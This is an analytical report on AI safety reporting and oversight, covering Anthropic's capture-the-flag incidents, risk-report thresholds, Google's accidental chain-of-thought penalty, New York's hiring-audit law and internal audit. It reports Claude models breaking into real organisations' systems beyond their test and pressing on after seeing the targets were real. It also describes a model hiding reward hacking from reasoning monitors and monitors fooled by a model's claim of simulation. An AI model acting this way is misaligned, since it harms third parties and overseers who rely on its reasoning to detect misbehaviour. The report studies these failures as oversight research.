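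In each incident, Anthropic had given Claude a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The earliest of the three incidents was in April. By the time Anthropic published, it had contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

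The incidents were evidently not hard to detect, since the review found them in about a day after they had been in the files for up to three months. Anthropic had no reason to look for them until a competitor's failure prompted it to.

The quick search was also incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents soon, but the search missed a set from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Rep. Casar's office later asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The missed set, found in August during preparations for METR's review, contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

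Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, apparently because it had to check which transcripts existed when preparing material for an outsider. An outside review can therefore lead a developer to find more of the problems even before the reviewers have read anything.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, including training records and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again but no others "of similar or worse severity".

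The search found the known incidents again, which is a useful check that it can detect this sort of break-in. The first pass would have discarded misbehaviour that leaves no trace of internet access, so the check does not show how well the search would detect it. The phrase "similar or worse" also sets a threshold, and readers do not learn whether there were milder cases.

Anthropic also changed its mind about what it had found. In July it described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. On this reading, people had set up the test badly and the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones, arguably reasonably. The main evidence was the models' chains of thought. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the most recent of the three models had stopped its attack when it realised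 the target was real.

Further experiments undermined both points. Anthropic restarted the models from various moments in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code repository. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuit of its task. It admits that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

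The July post already contained some of the evidence for the harsher reading. It quoted Mythos 5's reasoning that uploading the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and it reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had continued its attack after recognising that the system was real. How a company classifies such behaviour affects what it flags, because an operational failure means the test needs repair, whereas misalignment counts against the model and affects its risk rating. Motivated judgement is a plausible explanation for the July reading, which was the more favourable one for Anthropic and appeared in a post that also contrasted the company's incidents with OpenAI's. Anthropic says it was in a hurry to disclose. Both explanations could be true, since someone in a hurry may accept a welcome conclusion sooner than an unwelcome one. Concealment is a poor explanation, because the company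 overturned its own reading and published the transcript that worried it most.

Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. More monitoring will not necessarily lead to more flagging. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors classified the attack as harmless on that basis. Anthropic's staff had at first accepted the same reasoning.

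### Threat models and severity words

A developer sets the scope of a risk report largely by choosing threat models, each of which describes how a particular harm could come about. Anthropic's August 2026 report has four, according to ai.rud.is: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, novel chemical and biological weapons, and non-novel chemical and biological weapons.

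Cyberattacks are not among them. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but finds the exclusion odd. It looks odder given that Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, described their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. The cybersecurity incidents did affect the August report, but only as evidence about misalignment.

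The misalignment section covers only eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, a model copying itself out of the company and interference with decisions in major governments. Misalignment counts as "severe" only if it could contribute to one of these pathways. The section excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. It also excludes the risks of future models, except where misalignment in a present model could make a later one misaligned.

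Mowshowitz objects to leaving out mistakes. He thinks most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in was incidental harm by models pursuing other ends, but that it still corrupted the training process. The developer has reason to draw a line somewhere, since a report on every software bug would be useless, but this line leaves out a kind of failure that had just occurred at a competitor.

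Within that scope, Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims, each with its own verdict.

| Claim | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown misalignment that is severe and context-dependent | Low |
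| 5 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Threat modelling | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low |

Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so tests should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Covert capabilities let a model evade the company's oversight, for instance by planning a harmful action without any sign of it in the chain of thought.

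A finding affects the conclusion only if it changes one of these verdicts, so the verdicts set the materiality threshold. The threshold is high because the verdicts concern catastrophic harm. Anthropic can acknowledge that its models are misaligned in known ways and still rate the expected harm "low". Mowshowitz accepts that claim if "harm" means catastrophic harm, but notes that this leaves out plenty of smaller harm. The break-ins at real companies raised the overall rating one step, from "very low" to "low".

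The verdicts also depend on one another, and Anthropic acknowledges that several of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. If models cannot easily hide misbehaviour, Anthropic's having seen no severe misalignment is evidence that there is none, but only if someone is looking for it. The models had not tried to hide the break-ins, yet Anthropic overlooked them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Mowshowitz therefore asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice misbehaviour.

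In Claim 7, the company judges its own choice of scope, and Mowshowitz rejects that judgment. He argues that a developer that lists eight dangers and prepares for those eight has shown little about how it would cope with one it did not expect. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a danger that reports tend to neglect, which is misalignment that spreads through a deployment while a model is in use. Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model does not mention it. Anthropic's earlier risk report on Mythos analyzed it, largely well in Redwood Research's view, but the later sections giving the overall assessment never referred to it. A report can therefore discuss a danger without taking it into account in the overall rating.

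Words such as "low" are also hard to add up or compare over time. Mowshowitz points out that Claim 8 alone should rule out an overall rating of "very low", because the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Yet Anthropic maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Either that statement covered only part of the risk, or "low" has more than one meaning in the report.

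A one-word rating also doesn't show whether the developer has become less confident in it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic gave its August rating of "low" for automated research and development with noticeably less conviction than before. The company's best tests of this ability had saturated, meaning they no longer registered improvements.

A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic used to define its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons by whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors. By August, the test was whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that, in Anthropic's assessment, its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. That finding would arguably have met the old threshold.

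There may be good reasons for the change. The old wording was vague, and Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario, though he worries that it excludes others. He also accepts that a company must sometimes be able to relax its rules, or it would never dare to make strict ones. But he thinks Anthropic changes its rules too readily, which defeats the purpose of agreeing in advance what a given finding will trigger. Anthropic disclosed the change in the introduction to its August report, which has a section on each revised threshold. But the company also writes the Responsible Scaling Policy that governs the scope and contents of its risk reports, so it decides both what to measure and where to set the thresholds.

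Publication is the last point at which a concern can be dropped, and the August report contains unusual evidence about this stage. Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of the misalignment section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The resulting review, which The Next Web describes, took 24 minutes. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version.

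The praise carries little weight, because a Claude model was assessing its maker's account of Claude models. The criticisms are more informative, since Anthropic called them fair and published them. The review also disclosed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the risk level, a dispute that the word "low" cannot convey. Anthropic wrote that two of the criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, and the incident remained redacted.

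## Evidence on what developers and deployers report and leave out

If developers gain from favourable findings, as the fourth premise holds, the results they publish should look better than their full set of results. Outsiders seldom know the full set, so most researchers have used indirect methods, such as comparing what a company publishes about its model with what others publish about it.

### Subjects that developers leave out

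Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 developer reports, published when a model was released, with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The comparison covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Annotators scored each report on each subject: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for an evaluation with enough detail to interpret it.

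Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64, and developers scored lower on all seven subjects. The gap is this large partly because of how the researchers found their sources. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so nearly every study contained one, but they included developers' reports whatever those contained. An outsider who tested a model for bias, found nothing of interest and published nothing is missing from the data rather than counted as a zero.

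Changes over time are more informative because they show developers dropping subjects they once covered. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers had reported these costs before, so a lack of methods cannot explain the drop. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit developers. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies "just don't report anything" because they don't want to look bad. Another said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Sensitive content got the most consistent coverage, which interviewees linked to companies' fear that offensive output would damage their reputations.

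Commercial interest does not fully explain the gaps in reporting. In the reports that accompanied new models, academic developers averaged 0.77, but non-profits averaged 0.56, the same as companies, and government bodies averaged 0.36. Interviewees also mentioned shortages of staff and of good tests. Academic and non-profit developers did, however, report more than companies on environmental impact, the topic on which interviewees gave the clearest motive for not reporting.

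The scores for individual developers vary by subject as much as by company. DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese developers, and Mistral is French.

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Privacy | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
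| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Anthropic ranks below DeepSeek here, although it has published many of the unflattering findings about catastrophic risk described above. Reuel and colleagues excluded catastrophic risk from their study. A single transparency score for each company would mislead, because a company can evidently report openly on one danger and not on another.

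Safety reports from 2026 are hard to compare for a similar reason. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, neither of which is among the four threat models in Anthropic's August risk report. But Anthropic discusses its models' cyber capabilities in its system cards, so comparing only the two reports would overstate what Anthropic leaves out.

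Asking every developer the same questions avoids this problem. The Foundation Model Transparency Index checks developers against 100 indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows how this works for one company. Google earned a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out. The index shows which questions a developer left unanswered, but it can't reveal an unfavourable test result if nobody outside the company knows the test took place.

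Sometimes outsiders know only that tests took place. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to publish its models' capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson said the model had been tested before release. Google therefore had test results that the public could not see, though they were not necessarily bad.

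### Choosing the best score

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) gives more direct evidence of selective reporting. It found that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.

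This practice inflates scores even if every vote is honest, because a measured score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, such as which users happened to vote. Suppose a company tests several equally good versions, and luck spreads their scores in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the higher of two scores will be about 0.56σ above the versions' true level, and the highest of ten about 1.54σ above it. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by roughly 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead on the leaderboard should win about 64% of its contests with the lower-ranked model.

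Some of the gain may be genuine, because a company that tries ten different versions may find a better one. But Singh and colleagues also submitted several versions to the real leaderboard and found that a company could gain an advantage even with identical versions, purely by luck. A company could remove most of the inflation by retesting its chosen version and publishing only the second score.

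This is the clearest evidence that developers publish selectively when they can, but it concerns popularity rather than safety, and the companies were using an option that the leaderboard's operator gave them. If a developer ran a safety test on ten versions of a model and reported only the best result, that selection would bias the result in the same way. Singh and colleagues could detect the private tests because the companies ran them on someone else's platform, whereas developers run most safety tests on their own platforms.

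### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 has been a large public test of reporting by deployers. It bars employers from using automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and notify applicants about the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible for it.

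The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires only that employers publish the figures.

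Employers also decide whether their tool is covered. The law applies if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different obligations, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

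In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) measured how many employers had published audits or notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a diligent applicant might. The researchers then checked what the students found and wrote to the employers. They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

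Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and the law treats them differently. The study therefore does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

| The employer | Has it broken the law? |
|---|---|
| uses no automated tool | No |
| uses a tool but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
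| uses a covered tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| has an audit but withholds it | Yes |
| has an audit and sends its notices by email or post | Not by omitting the notice from its website |
| has posted the documents where few people will find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

An applicant looking at the employer's website cannot tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied but could not calculate a violation rate, because they did not know how many employers used a covered tool. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

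The published audits contain signs of selection. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had removed its audit from its website before the students began searching, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer, which did not reply to the researchers, may have stopped using the tool in New York.

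An employer with a bad result can have a financial reason to hide it that an employer with a good result doesn't have. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for violating the law at $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

Published audits can leave out a lot of data. City rules let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. Employers omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, and most of the missing ratios concerned Indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that employers can also exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the choice. Both exclusions can be defensible, but they also let an employer affect the result without falsifying anything.

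### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The city had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

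Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations the state found concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The difference between the state's count and the city's suggests that the city missed a lot in documents it already had. But the 17 are only potential violations, so the review does not establish how many companies broke the law.

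The city relied mostly on complaints to find other violations. When state auditors tested the city's hotline by calling to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working hotline would have had limited value, since applicants who do not know that an employer uses a tool have no reason to call. According to a statement from the comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

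The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its check could hardly have found any, because all 32 companies it covered were ones researchers had already identified as having published an audit. The city agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Companies that published an audit therefore remain easier to scrutinise than companies that published nothing.

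The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, cites the law as an example of a scope that appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Wright and colleagues, however, think researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor, because nobody knows which employers use covered tools.

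### Google's accidental penalty

Developers also publish findings that embarrass them, as Anthropic did about its biological-weapons filters. Google did so in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which the company had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its chain of thought.

The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut that doesn't accomplish the task, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. Training makes a model do more of what earns high scores and less of what earns penalties. In this run the penalty also depended on the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

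According to figures from Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them over the course of training. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Over the same period, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions.

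If shortcuts rose in line with the 26% increase in suspicious features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would have been 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones would have risen from about 11 to about 46. This estimate is rough because suspicious features are an imperfect measure of how many shortcuts there were.

Google found that in a comparable run, where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the explanation that the penalty taught the first model not to mention hacking, but the comparison covers only two runs, and the first was small and not part of any production model.

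Someone who monitored the first model only by reading its reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. Google cites this episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer could also use a true statistic like this to mislead readers. Google could have reported the 61% fall as a success, and nobody outside the company would have had the data to object, but it published the figures that contradicted that claim.

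The disclosure is good evidence that developers sometimes volunteer unflattering findings, because outsiders had little chance of discovering the accident. However, it damaged Google less than some admissions would have, because the model was not on sale and the result supported a policy that Google wanted to defend. Admitting the same fault in a product would be stronger evidence of the company's candour.

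### What silence can mean

A company may also leave something out of its report because nobody has tested for it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Such a model could more easily hide its intentions from a monitor. Google had no result to withhold when it released the model, because the benchmark later used to find this ability did not yet exist.

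How much a reader should infer from silence depends on what the company would have done with bad news. Let *p* be the chance that a company has a serious problem, before anyone considers what it has published. Let *d* be the chance that it would find and disclose the problem if it had one. If a company without the problem never reports one, then:

P(problem, given silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

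Suppose the chance *p* that a company has a problem is 30%, and *d* is the chance that it would disclose one. If *d* is 90%, the company's silence reduces the chance that it has a problem to about 4%. If *d* is 10%, the chance is still about 28%, so the silence is almost no evidence. Readers usually don't know *d*, and they can't calculate it from the disclosures alone, because a company that has published one problem may have had only that one or may have had twenty.

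Ranking companies by how many problems they publish can therefore reverse their true order. If one company has ten problems and publishes eight, while another has twenty and publishes two, the first will look four times as bad. Customers or regulators who respond to the count will punish the more candid company and give both a reason to publish less. Government counts of AI tools are similarly hard to interpret. City & State (2026) reports that the state comptroller criticised New York City for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson pointed out that the city's latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies are using more AI, reporting it more honestly, or both.

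Readers could protect themselves by assuming the worst about any company that stays silent, which would encourage companies with clean records to publish. This works best when everyone knows that the company has something to report on. Under Local Law 144, this assumption would be unfair to employers that use no automated tools and so have no audit that could clear them.

To learn whether employers that publish no audit have worse tools, the city would need to draw a random sample of employers, including those that have published nothing, and use its legal powers to establish which of them use a covered tool. A single auditor would then calculate impact ratios for all the covered tools. If the tools without published audits did about as well as the others, employers would probably have innocent reasons for not publishing. If many more of them fell below 0.8, employers would appear to be withholding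 bad results or avoiding audits they expected to go badly. This comparison was not possible in the comptroller's review, because every company in it had published an audit.

An outsider could use a similar comparison within an AI company to check whether it withholds unfavourable results more often than favourable ones. The outsider would draw a random sample from a list of all the company's completed safety tests, classify each result as favourable or unfavourable without knowing whether it had been published, and then compare the publication rates. If the company published 80% of its favourable results and 40% of its unfavourable ones, a sample of about 25 of each would usually be enough to reveal the difference. The outsider would still have to consider other reasons for withholding a result, such as the danger of helping someone build a weapon.

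A company's list of its tests would have to include each test before anyone knew the result. Otherwise, the company could leave out the tests that went badly. Even a complete list would omit any tests the company chose not to run, so someone else would have to test the same model to find the problems those tests might have revealed.

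## Independence inside the company

Someone inside the company has to keep the list of its safety tests, and that person may have to record a test that a manager would rather leave off. Whether they can do so without risking their job depends on how independent they are of the manager. No employee is fully independent of their employer, but some have much better protection than others.

An auditor's independence depends on who appoints her, sets her pay and budget, receives her reports and can dismiss her. If the head of research holds all these powers, the auditor has little protection when she criticises the research. If the board of directors holds them, she can criticise the head of research, or even the chief executive, at much less risk. She still depends on the company's success, especially if she owns shares in it.

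Independence is distinct from objectivity (weighing evidence without favouring a conclusion) and competence (the ability to find what is wrong). Samuel Bowman worked for Anthropic, but he could not favour the answer that suited the company in its blind test because he did not know which models were saboteurs. An auditor who answers only to the board is independent of the executives, but may share their optimism or know too little about AI to notice that a test is too easy. Independence is the easiest for an outsider to check because it depends on reporting lines and contracts rather than on anyone's state of mind.

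### The three lines model

Many companies, particularly in finance, divide responsibility for risk according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies this model to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line advises them, monitors them and challenges their decisions. The third line is the internal audit function, a standing team that takes no part in running the business and reports to the board on whether the company manages its risks well. Employees outside this function can also carry out internal audits.

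Suppose a developer wants to release a new model. The research team, in the first line, tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and installs filters. A safety team, in the second line, decides which test results would require stronger safeguards, reviews the research team's work and may object to the release. The internal auditors, who do not need to repeat the tests, check whether the research team chose its tests before seeing the results, whether the safety team's objections reached the chief executive, and whether the filters run everywhere people use the model. They report their findings to the board, which can replace the chief executive.

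The board needs independent information because most directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Adding reviewers does not always help, because uncoordinated reviewers may give the board several reports on one danger and none on another.

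### Schuett's argument

In a text updated in 2024, Schuett found no sign in public information that the leading AI developers had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. He thinks this matters because the people who test a model during training are often the people who built it. They want to release it soon, and may play down a worrying result without realising it. Safety frameworks create a similar problem. If a company has promised to pause when its safeguards are inadequate, everyone involved has a reason to find them adequate, because a pause would hurt the company so much.

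Internal auditors could sit in on staff meetings about test results and question convenient interpretations. They could also examine how the company decides which tests to run, and compare its choices with other developers'. They could try to predict later results from earlier ones to learn how much the tests reveal about the system's behaviour in other settings.

Schuett's second argument is about the board. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them. Altman returned, and some directors resigned. Schuett admits that nobody can tell whether an internal audit function would have changed what happened, but the episode shows that a lot can depend on what executives tell a board.

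He also suggests that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may hesitate to tell her manager, who wants to release it, or a journalist, who might publish details that help someone misuse it. Telling an auditor who reports to the board avoids both problems, although internal auditors don't usually handle such reports.

The main weakness is that executives can capture the auditors through informal influence, even if they have no formal authority over the audit team. Research on other industries has found that auditors struggle constantly to stay independent. Auditors can also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He considers such a delay worthwhile, but an executive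 facing a competitor's launch may disagree. Finally, few people know both auditing and advanced AI.

Schuett has no evidence from AI companies, since he knew of none with an internal audit function to study. The studies he cites from other industries link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so these studies do not establish how much the auditors contribute. His case is still reasonable, because an audit team costs little compared with training a model, and he does not claim it would be enough without outside auditors and, eventually, regulation.

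### Choices in setting up an audit team

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they audit and what they may see. They divide the possible scope into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
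| Model | Dangerous abilities; whether filters and refusals withstand attack | Quickly, as models change and users find new ways around safeguards | Theft of the weights |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | How often the model would misbehave; whether the company should have released it |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, what they know, who can overrule them | Slowest | Whether the safeguards work |

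The lapse in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters shows why the level of an audit matters. A model-level audit could have found that the filters worked well when they were on, and a governance-level audit could have found a sensible policy on using them. Auditors working at the system level would have exposed the lapse by sending a test message through each platform, if their list of platforms included the affected ones.

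Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive of the three, since they rely mostly on interviews and documents. This could tempt a company to do little else. Gomez and colleagues warn against this, citing Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but had not fixed a known software flaw, which attackers used to break in.

A company's own employees know its systems and can read sensitive material without taking it off the premises. But those who know enough to audit a safeguard often helped design it recently, and they may be slow to see its faults or reluctant to report them. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before employees audit their old work. They also note that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who waits a year may return to a system that has changed three times.

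A company can instead hire an outside firm to do all of its internal auditing. The firm brings established methods and can start quickly, but the company has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may hope to sell the same client other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture in which an employee leads the audits and brings in specialists for particular tasks. That employee can keep the most sensitive material from the specialists, but the arrangement creates some confusion over who is responsible for a finding. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

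Audits of high-risk areas usually happen once a year, which suits reporting lines and committees better than models. Auditing everything quarterly would take safety staff away from their work, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a serious incident. For sudden problems they suggest short reviews of six to eight weeks, which are less thorough. Software can also check some controls continuously, but someone then has to audit the software, because it can miss problems. Anthropic's new monitors, for example, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

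Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might need by sensitivity. Organisation charts and board minutes are fairly safe to share, and written procedures are less so. Interviews and incident records are more sensitive because they can reveal how staff bypass the procedures. Technical material, such as weights and logs, is the most dangerous to leak. An auditor who sees only the procedures can judge whether a safeguard would work if everyone followed them, but not whether anyone does. If the company withholds the rest, Gomez and colleagues think the auditor should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing. This would also help when the company chooses what auditors see, because the board would learn that they had not seen everything.

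### Review teams at AI companies

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for weaknesses in its colleagues' safety work. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader describes it as a "second line of defense" behind the people who run the evaluations and build the safeguards. It also belongs in the second line of the three lines model, because its reviews inform decisions by the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The team's members should be unusually competent reviewers because they also deliberately build misbehaving models in their research, partly to have examples on which to test an argument that a model is safe.

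The team's best-known review is of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. According to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the reviewers had all the information that the report's writers had, checked its facts and analysed many of the results themselves. They agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the framing. Bowman and colleagues add that the reviewers doubted parts of the argument and evidence, as METR did in its parallel review. The report's writers did not accept every criticism, and they published the review with some disagreements unresolved.

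Those published disagreements are good evidence that the reviewers could speak freely, at least when they agreed with the main conclusion. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if they rejected it. They had also worked with the authors through several rounds of revision, which probably improved the report but made the reviewers less like auditors, because they were judging a text they had helped to shape.

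Bowman says that preparing the report involved talking to hundreds of people and revealed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although it mattered to two or three of the routes to catastrophe. The work also led Anthropic to revise its threat models and change how it trained later models. But the internal reviewers missed a misunderstanding among Anthropic's staff about whether training had discouraged the model from revealing harmful intentions in its reasoning, and it emerged only through METR's questions.

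Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. It again gave the team the passages it had redacted from the public version, and METR (2026) received a draft of the team's review. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the current one, Anthropic collects internal feedback on each risk report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. They must then send the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a real safeguard, but directors normally read the criticism only after the executives have decided. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

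The policy also has the Responsible Scaling Officer approve releases, interpret the policy and receive reports that the company has broken it, jobs that the three lines model would separate. Each year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. Employees provide another check, since at least 200 of them must receive each risk report without redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted reports.

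Internal compliance checks have found failures, mostly small ones. In its first-year review of the policy, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed work. That may well be true, but the extension also shows that a company can respond to a missed standard by changing it.

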